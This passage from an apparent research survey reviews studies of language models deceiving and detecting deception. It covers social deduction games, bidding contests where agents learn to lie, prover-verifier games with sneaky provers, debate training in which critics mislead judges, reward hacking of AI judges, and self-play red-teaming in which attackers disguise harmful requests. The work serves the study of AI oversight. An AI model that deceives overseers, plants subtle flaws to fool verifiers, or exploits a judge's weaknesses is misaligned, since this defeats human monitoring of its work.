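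These ratings measure more than lying and detecting lies, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by killing where nobody sees them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analyzed 1,100 Among Us games and found that agents equivocated more often than they lied outright. They deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their win rates.

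Team size may also explain part of the gap. A crewmate is one of five on its team and an impostor is one of two, so a skilled crewmate has less influence on the result than a skilled impostor. Detection ratings would then vary less between models than deception ratings, even if the skills themselves varied equally.

The party game Two Truths and One Lie avoids both problems because it has no teams or tasks. *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* proposes a tournament in which one model writes two true statements and a lie, and another has to pick out the lie. Each model plays both roles against the others. A model's LieScore reflects how hard its lies are to detect, and its DetectScore how reliably it finds other models' lies. A detector that guesses at random is right a third of the time, which gives the scores a clear baseline.

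Catching a liar may also depend on whether someone else comes forward with evidence. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, isolate this factor in a small version of Mafia, the party game also known as Werewolf. Three players remain after the first night: a mafioso, a detective who knows the mafioso's identity, and a villager who knows nothing. The villager has to decide which of the other two to believe. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their model is

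ln(p/(1 − p)) = v(m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deception, d is the detective's skill at disclosure and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If the detective is more convincing by one unit, the mafioso wins 27% of games when v = 1 and 12% when v = 2. If the mafioso is more convincing by one unit, the figures are 73% and 88%. A more sensitive villager therefore does worse against a liar who is more convincing than the honest witness.

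Costa and Vicente fitted the model to 14,000 games among ten language models, and it also predicted results for combinations of players left out of the fit. Larger language models were not consistently better. As the villager, the small Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, about the same as guessing. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B kept its role hidden throughout 69.9% of its games, which left even perceptive villagers with little evidence.

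### Whether detection keeps up in stronger models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that models with greater general ability were better at both lying and detecting lies in Mafia, but that detection improved faster. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion from the Among Us tournament. The paper measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

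The two results may be compatible. Engels and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and reasoning models produced the gap in Among Us. Differences in team composition could also explain part of the disagreement. In the Mafia games, one model played all five villagers against a single mafioso, so any improvement in the model benefited five players. In Among Us, models of different strengths shared a team, so each crewmate's model had less effect on how the team performed.

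Engels and colleagues also tested debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and an untrained judge picks the winner. On three of four sets of questions, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not. Stronger debaters may have gained no advantage because a more persuasive model also argues more persuasively for the right answer. On the fourth set, ability made little difference in either role.

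In a third tournament, the two skills rose together. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play more than 1,000 games in ten settings, including a hospital, an insurance company and a police force. Before each mission, every player secretly chose to cooperate or defect. Defectors earned a bonus for sabotaging the mission without the cooperators identifying them. Cooperators earned points for correct accusations and lost points for false ones, so accusing everyone was a poor strategy.

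Models that accused more accurately also tended to succeed more often as defectors. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best accuser, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best defector, winning nearly half of its games in that role. Claude chose to defect only about 5% of the time, versus 80% for Gemini, so its score is based on far fewer attempts, and it may have defected mainly when conditions looked favorable. Tournaments that assign roles at random avoid this problem, but they can't show how often a model would choose to deceive.

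In these tournaments, stronger models are usually better at both deceiving and detecting deception, but which skill improves faster depends on the models, the game and the makeup of the teams. The results therefore don't establish whether detection keeps up with deception. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the balance may be different in the newest ones.

AI deceivers may also be harder for skeptics to catch than human ones. Kao (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, gave a GPT-4 Turbo detector transcripts of Mafia games and asked it to identify the mafia. It was less accurate on 35 games played by GPT-4o agents than on games played by people. GPT-4o may have lied more convincingly, or its innocent players may have given the detector fewer clues.

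All of these skeptics relied on what players said and did. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained a probe on contrasting examples from outside the game and applied it to Phi-4's activations during Among Us. Given a random deceptive action and a random honest one, the probe gave the deceptive action the higher suspicion score 99% of the time. For outright lies, the figure was 94%. However, almost all deception came from impostors, and Phi-4's instructions told it which role it had, so the probe may have partly detected the role rather than the deception. Phi-4 was also not trained to evade the probe.

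### Training one side against fixed opponents

Training can improve a skeptic when the reward depends directly on detection. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded models for naming players' hidden roles from partial transcripts. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon, a game in which hidden players sabotage a group's missions, and from about 46% to 65% in Werewolf. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, the results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38.

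*AVCORP* (2026) reports more mixed gains. It trained detectors on 225 recorded Avalon games and tested them on games between people. Every trained detector did better round by round, mainly because it found more of the evil players. Gains in final verdicts were less consistent. Trained detectors named exactly the right players in 20% to 46.7% of games, while the untrained model did so in 20% or 40%, depending on its instructions.

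*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li et al., 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the two sides. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games against a much larger, fixed model, Gemma-3-27B. Qwen played on both the majority side and the hidden side, and its reward depended mainly on which team won. The researchers then tested it on those games and three new ones, against Gemma and against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training.

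| Qwen3-4B's role and opponent | Win rate before reinforcement learning | Win rate after 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side against the new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side against the new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Qwen improved about as much as a skeptic against the new opponent as it did against Gemma. Its gain as a deceiver was 22.5 percentage points against Gemma but zero against the new opponent, so it had apparently learned to exploit weaknesses specific to Gemma. Testing only against Gemma, its training opponent, would have suggested that deception had improved more than detection.

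Better teamwork explains part of the majority side's gain. After training, players called for votes against named suspects in 32% of their speeches, up from 8%. In Werewolf, the Seer, who can learn other players' roles, shared its findings more often. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 before training. A monitor that works alone cannot coordinate with teammates, so it might gain less from similar training.

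Qwen's deception also changed in kind. When it played on the hidden side, the share of its speeches that contained a known falsehood fell from 13% to 8%, while the share that cast suspicion on a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. A false statement of fact is easier to refute from the game record than a vague suspicion. For a time, hidden players also copied their opponents, much like a forger copying the honest distribution. Near-copies of opponents' speeches rose from 2% to 45% after 120 updates, then fell to 3% after 240.

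The change carried over from the games to conversations in which an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Between the start of reinforcement learning and update 240, outright lies fell from 47% of conversations to 31%. Partial lies, in which the model concealed or evaded the truth, rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. A monitor that looked only for false statements would report less lying, even though the model was about as likely to mislead as before.

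A win-or-loss reward worked better for He and colleagues than for Zhang and colleagues. One likely reason is that He's team first trained the model to imitate winning players. They also replayed each starting position eight times and compared the results, which partly separates good play from a lucky deal. Even so, longer training made the model worse at new games. Between updates 180 and 240, its win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% on the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on new ones.

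### Bidders that learned to win with lies

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Deception* that competition makes AI agents deceptive. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a client's contract. In one, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can meet only the budget, and the other only the deadline. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o compares each statement with the bidder's true abilities and counts the lies.

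Six models took turns as the main bidder. After a session, the bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy in words, but its parameters didn't change. When the instructions allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56, and the share of its turns that contained a lie rose from 0.70 to 0.82. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.48, and the share of its turns that contained a lie rose from 0.64 to 0.78.

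The increase in win rates may be partly due to a change in session format. The earlier figures come from sessions in which each bidder made a single proposal and the client usually chose neither, so the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 0.16 for any model. The strategy-revision procedure uses five-round sessions, and in the study's other multi-round sessions the client always chose one of the bidders. If the later figures also come from sessions where the client always chose one, a bidder with no advantage would win half the time. Qwen's 0.56 would be only slightly better than that, and the other five models, at 0.24 to 0.46, would lose more often than they win.

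The evidence that lying increased is also uneven. Ying and colleagues write that Qwen's lies became both denser and more numerous, but their table shows the number per session falling slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. The earlier density figures are hard to interpret. A bidder that makes one proposal has only one turn, so the share of turns containing a lie should equal the share of sessions containing a lie, but for Qwen the paper reports 0.70 for turns and 0.94 for sessions.

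The paper's strongest claim is that deception is *evolutionarily stable*. Biologists use this term for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once almost everyone in a population uses it. Let u(X, Y) be the payoff to a bidder using strategy X against a rival using Y. Deception D is stable against honesty H if u(D, D) > u(H, D), or if these are equal and u(D, H) > u(H, H). To test this, researchers would need to introduce honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and see whether honesty spreads.

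Ying and colleagues didn't run that test. Each bidder revised its strategy only once, and its rival never revised at all. The closest they came was to tell some bidders to win without lying. On a subset of ten scenarios, Gemini won every session under this instruction, which seems to contradict the claim that honesty can't compete. But it still lied in about 40% of its turns, so this wasn't a fair test of honesty. Strategies that bidders developed under instructions to deceive carried over better to new scenarios, where Qwen won all of its sessions, compared with 67% using strategies developed under the instruction to be honest.

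The client never learned either. It couldn't verify the bidders' claims and never found out whether the winner kept its promises. In terms of the inspection game, a check had almost no chance of exposing a lie, so checking more often could not have deterred lying. A client that learned from broken promises might start to demand proof or distrust unusually good offers, and the same lies might then stop working. The study is evidence that agents will deceive when deception is rewarded and goes unpunished, but it can't show whether deception survives against a skeptic that adapts.

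*OpenDeception* simulates conversations between a user and an AI model with a hidden goal, and trains a model called TrustNet to estimate how susceptible the user is. TrustNet learns from pairs of controlled responses because the researchers considered absolute trust scores unreliable. It could be used to warn people before they trust a deceptive system too much. This training addresses the deceived side of the interaction, but TrustNet only predicts susceptibility and doesn't learn to resist deception, and the deceiving models don't adapt to its warnings.

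### Training both sides

In an early experiment where both sides learned, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2019 trained simulated hiders and seekers against each other in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. Each strategy countered the previous one, but only a time-shift test could show whether this was escalation. The hiders also mostly blocked the seekers' view and path, which isn't the same as causing a false belief.

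Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a single model to play every role in Werewolf with the same parameters. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%, which suggests that deception improved. The evidence that detection improved is weaker. Villagers who survived recognized deception more often than those who were eliminated (51% compared with 34%), but such a difference between successful and unsuccessful players could exist without any training.

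Training can also collapse in this kind of self-play. He et al. tried a version in which Qwen3-4B controlled both teams. After 40 updates, its win rate against Gemma on the training games had risen from 56.7% to 68.6%, although it had never played against Gemma during reinforcement learning. Near update 90, training collapsed and the model produced text until it reached the length limit. Restarting the run didn't help. None of their 12 runs against a fixed opponent collapsed.

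In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Rewarding it only for winning did not teach it to detect the impostor. A model that began with some ability to identify impostors soon lost it and voted for every player with equal probability.

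The researchers therefore added two training signals. After each message, they asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for and trained it to give the right answer a higher probability. Crewmates also earned a reward for messages that made the others more likely to suspect the impostor. If a message led three crewmates to each raise their probability for the impostor from 0.25 to 0.40, the speaker earned 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. An impostor lost the same amount for such a message and gained when its messages shifted suspicion elsewhere. With both signals, the crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

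That comparison used a fixed impostor. The researchers then trained new crewmates and impostors over several rounds, each side against earlier versions of the other. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% within a few rounds, even against impostors trained specifically to beat them. The crewmates withstood an adaptive deceiver, at least in this game. But the reported curves don't include matches between distant rounds, so we can't tell from them whether both sides kept improving or cycled through the same strategies.

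The impostors learned to accuse other players and to talk like crewmates. Crewmates who hadn't witnessed the killing sometimes believed the accusations and repeated them. The researchers describe these tactics but didn't measure how often they worked in each round, so the experiment doesn't show whether the impostors' lies became subtler.

The crewmates also found ways to win without detecting lies. When all of them trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the impostor, the only player who spoke. This strategy produced nearly perfect win rates in the first round, but it would fail against an impostor that also stayed silent or alongside a crewmate that hadn't learned the convention. To prevent this strategy, the researchers kept one crewmate frozen. They also needed a *KL penalty*, a training cost that keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model.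 When the penalty was too weak, the discussions turned into random text.

Trained crewmates usually named the impostor and described what they had seen, such as a player leaving the room where the body lay, but they also often invented evidence. Their reward depended on whether a message moved the others towards the right suspect, so a convincing lie earned as much as a true observation. A monitor that is rewarded for persuading people of correct verdicts would have the same incentive, so developers would need to check its evidence as well as its conclusions.

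## Verifiers trained with deliberately deceptive provers

The trained crewmates had to find the truth and also persuade others of it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *prover-verifier game* for neural networks, which gives these jobs to different learners. The *prover* sends a message about a yes-or-no problem, and the *verifier*, a weaker network, uses the message to choose an answer. The verifier's reward depends on answering correctly, while the prover's depends on getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is right.

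The prover and verifier both gain from a clear proof when the right answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover can gain only by deceiving. Anil and colleagues wanted the verifier to learn a rule that is *complete* (some prover can convince it of every true "yes") and *sound* (no prover can convince it of a false "yes").

In one task, a small image contains a plus sign, and the verifier must determine whether the plus is blue. It can see only part of the image, so the prover gives it a location to check. The verifier follows a complete and sound rule if it checks the color there, but not if it trusts the prover without checking.

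### Why the order of moves matters

The player that moves first in this game commits to a strategy before the other player chooses one. A neural network's strategy is its trained parameters.

Suppose half of the right answers are "yes", and the prover commits to a strategy before the verifier learns to interpret its messages. Training minimizes the prover's loss, −ln q, where q is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than q = 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If they let the verifier assign "yes" a probability of 90% in half of the cases and 10% in the other half, the average loss is ½(0.11 + 2.30), or about 1.20. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell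 what is true.

Now suppose the verifier commits first to checking the color at the suggested spot. The prover can't change this rule, so its best response is to point to the blue plus whenever there is one. When there is none, no message will convince the verifier. An unsound rule would be worse for the verifier, because the prover would exploit it. Like the inspector who announces a checking rate, the verifier benefits from committing.

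Anil and colleagues worked through all eight possible orders, including when the two sides learn which problem they face.

| Order of commitment | Does equilibrium give a complete and sound rule? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, then the prover and the problem in either order (two orders) | Always | Nothing |
| Both at once, then the problem | Sometimes | The verifier may ignore the prover, which then has no reason to send proofs |
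| Prover, verifier, problem | Not reliably | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Problem before the verifier commits (four orders) | Not reliably | The verifier can adopt the right answer to that problem without learning to check anything |

They updated the two networks in turn. The verifier's accuracy during training could not show that it was sound, because it might have learned to spot some telltale habit of its partner. So they froze the verifier and optimized the prover further against it. In the image task, the verifier still accepted every true "yes" and rejected at least 99% of false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover also accepted every true "yes" but rejected none of the false ones, because it had learned to accept the prover's claims without checking them. (The paper's tables label the rejection figures "precision", but its captions call them specificity,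 which is the only reading that fits the zeros.)

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran the first large test with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, plus 100,000 similar problems generated by ChatGPT. The prover writes a full solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. The paper gives their sizes only as ratios of training compute, and in the main experiment the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

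A single model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. The *helpful* prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the *sneaky* prover for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
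2. They train the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, with a small KL penalty. In the main run, they stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

Both models restart from their original parameters each round, so only the verifier's collection of examples changes. The models also train on separate halves of the problems.

The reward compares solutions to the same problem. Any solution that the verifier scores below the batch average earns −1. A solution that scores 0.6 above the average earns the helpful prover 0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. The same score earns the sneaky prover −0.6 if the solution is correct and 0.6 if it is wrong.

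The sneaky prover needed more training with each round to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. This could have been a side effect of sharing parameters with the helpful prover, so the researchers also trained separate sneaky provers, using three different rewards, against verifiers from five rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these separate provers succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers from after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds still succeeded until round 4.

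These figures measure how much training an attacker needs, not what share of wrong solutions a verifier catches. With more training, an attacker might have beaten the later verifiers too. The figures are still better evidence than a score against old opponents, because each attacker trained to beat the verifier it faced. In a separate test, the verifier had to pick the best solution from a set written by that round's helpful prover, where half the solutions were wrong. Later verifiers picked a correct one more often.

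The sneaky prover also became subtler. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to contain a single flaw in otherwise sound work. When GPT-4 graded small portions of each solution, the average grade rose over the rounds but the lowest grade stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still find the flaw.

At the end of the first round, a small classifier could tell almost perfectly which prover had written a solution, but in the last round it did little better than chance. The sneaky prover had come to imitate the helpful prover's style, much as a generative adversarial network learns to imitate real images. The verifier still improved because it could also check the mathematics, which remained wrong in the sneaky prover's solutions.

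Kirchner and colleagues then asked whether people found the solutions easier to check. In the main study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when those solutions came from later rounds. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the original model, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

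The human evaluators' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that lies refined against a small verifier also work better on people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

### Why the verifier kept improving

The answer key was essential because it provided the correct labels. When a wrong solution fools one verifier, the next verifier trains on solutions of that kind, labeled correctly, so the prover's successes supply the examples the verifier lacks. Keeping solutions from earlier rounds also works like a hall of fame, which makes cycling less likely.

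A prover may learn to deceive without being instructed to. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues used a single prover with no assigned role and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier. They trained it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then added labeled samples of its solutions to the next verifier's training examples. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds. The verifiers became more resistant to other kinds of attacker in some tests but not all.

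In the same flawed pilot, however, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions from this version. If that result holds, a good supply of labeled errors can make a verifier more robust, but making solutions easier for people to check requires rewarding an honest prover for being both correct and convincing.

The form of the reward also mattered. In another version, which gave a fixed penalty to solutions that did not fit their role without also penalizing unconvincing ones, the two provers quickly developed distinct styles and kept them. The sneaky prover then needed less training to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the trend reversed only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier had learned to recognize the writer instead of the errors. A monitor trained on a designated liar could make the same mistake, and it would then do badly against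 a model that lies in its ordinary style.

Results also depended on the compute gap between the two models. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. With equal compute, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they acknowledge that better training settings might have helped. If they are right, a copy of the monitored model would be a poor choice of monitor for this kind of training.

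### The accuracy lost to checkability

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only for correctness. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors were slow and inaccurate at judging them. The accuracy that a model gives up to stay checkable is its *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, estimate the tax in this experiment at 20 percentage points, since the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems and the prover trained only for correctness solved 80%.

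Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by training two models in sequence. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, so the verifier still faces an adaptive deceiver.

The solver and translators were Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right. The sneaky translator needed more training to succeed in the second round than in the first.

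The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of its loss. They ran only two rounds and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Separating solving from translating also changes what the verifier examines. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator must argue for those wrong answers too. Even when the answer is right, the translation need not reflect how the solver reached it. This is acceptable if developers only want to know whether an answer is correct, but a proof written afterwards by another model would be of little use for detecting bad intentions in a model's reasoning.

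### Verifiers that ask questions

In the games above, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show that this limits what the verifier can check. They also show that Anil and colleagues' guarantee depends on restricting the strategies available to each side. Without those restrictions, a verifier-first equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

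Hammond and Adam-Day's alternative measures each side by its worst case instead of its average. A verifier that fails on one problem in 1,000 has an average accuracy of 99.9%, but a prover can fool it every time that problem comes up. They prove that under this measure, when the verifier commits first, the approximate equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. The verifier can also exchange several messages with the prover, which in theory lets it check a wider class of problems. Cross-examining two provers that can't communicate widens the class further.

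The first test of these ideas used pairs of small graphs, and the verifier had to decide whether the two graphs had the same structure. A verifier that could question one prover learned to classify almost every pair correctly. For example, it could pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other. The other formats brought no improvement, though the task particularly suits this kind of questioning.

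In the second, harder test, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, verifiers that could question one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

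Some of that advantage may have come from better use of the true labels in training rather than from interaction with a prover. The researchers trained the models only on cases that the verifier had judged correctly, which made a lone verifier increasingly likely to reject everything. When they replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, it became much more accurate without any prover.

### Debate trained by self-play

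Debate replaces the helpful and sneaky roles with two rivals, each rewarded for convincing a judge. Training the debaters therefore requires no known correct answers. If false claims are easier to attack than true ones, a debater should gain by telling the truth.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that such training can help the judge. Their debaters, based on Llama 3 8B, argued about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts and then frozen. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters trained.

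The debaters learned to support their claims, and quoted almost twice as many words in their speeches. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, much as developers might use a held-out monitor. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for the models trained without an opponent. This suggests that the models without an opponent had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the judge used in training.

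Most of the advantage of debate came from showing the judge both sides, and rebuttals seem to have added little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time when it read an argument for only one side, 75% when it read independently written arguments for both sides, and 77% in debates.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used stronger models at Google DeepMind and harder mathematics problems. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both a solver, which proposed a solution, and a critic, which argued against it. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

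Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it had learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the answer key directly. The critic raised the peak only modestly, but avoiding the later collapse matters more, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

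Kenton and colleagues also ran a small time-shift test, pairing each side with slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The solver kept improving for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. They could have missed a slower cycle, because they paired only versions that were 5% of the training run apart.

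The critic also had an incentive to deceive, because it earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every case. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic increasingly misled the judge.

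Training both debaters does not guarantee success either. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover that broke its argument into smaller claims and an *estimator* that judged how likely each claim was to be true. A larger language model supplied the correct labels. In theory, honest provers should do well in this game, but the models settled into uninformative exchanges or exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

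Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the incentives favor and what gradient training can find. They argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but they used models with only 1 billion parameters and at most 100 training iterations, so larger models might do better. They also treated the prover as committing first, the order that leads to uninformative messages in Anil and colleagues' simpler game.

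### What is missing without an answer key

Without an answer key, developers can't give the verifier the corrections that improved it in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. They could use its own verdicts as labels, but this would preserve its mistakes. Suppose a verifier reads 1,000 solutions, of which 300 are wrong, and accepts 60 of the wrong ones. The next verifier would learn from 60 wrong solutions marked as correct. The prover is learning to produce this kind of solution, so their number would probably grow with each round.

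Freezing the judge avoids this problem, but the judge's ability then limits what training can achieve. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training critics with the answer key. A critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong with reasonable accuracy, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the frozen judge to the right verdict. Debate can therefore fail to reveal the truth even when the critic can recognize it.

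The judge's ability also matters in debates between models with no special training. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat a single advocate only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known scientific questions. After people read a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

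Developers would also no longer be able to train a prover specifically to deceive. They can reward a sneaky prover for wrong answers only if they know which answers are wrong. Otherwise they can reward it only for being convincing, and they can't tell whether it succeeds by lying better or by giving better answers.

Even a complete answer key usually covers only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. For a monitor, the equivalent would be a model that completes its task correctly while misreporting how it did so.

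Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on many subjects that have answer keys and hoping the skills carry over to subjects that don't. They trained on only one set of fairly easy problems, so their results can't show whether this would work.

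## Attackers and defenders trained together for robustness

Developers can judge some contests without an answer key. For example, if an attacker tries to make a model reveal a secret number, a short program can check whether the number appears in the reply. *Adversarial training* uses such contests to make a model *robust*, meaning it behaves as intended even when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The model that learns from these inputs is the *defender*.

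The attacker is a deceiver when it disguises the input it sends to the defender, such as by making a harmful request look harmless or a stranger's instruction look like the user's. The defender is then the skeptic, but unlike a monitor, which judges another model's work, it judges the text it receives.

The method comes from image classifiers, which may mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to solve

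min_θ E[max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of changes that the attacker may make. The attacker looks for the most harmful change in S, and the network learns to label the changed image correctly. Networks that had trained against a weak attack resisted it but still failed against a stronger one. Later researchers found that networks often failed on changes outside S as well.

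Developers of language models can't list every text that might mislead a model. Instead, they can train a second model to search for such texts, and they can use the ones it finds in place of a complete list.

### One model in both roles

*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Developers usually find inputs that defeat a fixed model, then retrain the model on them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced *Self-RedTeam*, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles at once.

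The attacker rewrites a request, either to disguise a harmful one or to make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten version and responds to it. A fixed classifier called WildGuard then determines whether the original request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused.

The defender gains *a* points for a harmless answer and loses *a* points for a harmful one. It also gains *b* points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses *b* points for doing the opposite. The attacker's score in the game is the negative of the defender's. The attacker gets another reward for keeping the intent of the original request, so it can't win by turning harmless requests into harmful ones.

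Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this game, the defender responds safely to every possible request if the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and at least 0 for any other safe answer, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

To see why, suppose that the defender gives an unsafe answer to some request at equilibrium. The attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. An attacker at equilibrium does at least this well, so the defender's average reward must already be −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

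The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and two learners may circle one instead. "Safe" here means judged safe by the referee. The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any request. If the game's rules restrict the attacker, the guarantee covers only the attacks those rules allow.

### The always-refuse equilibrium

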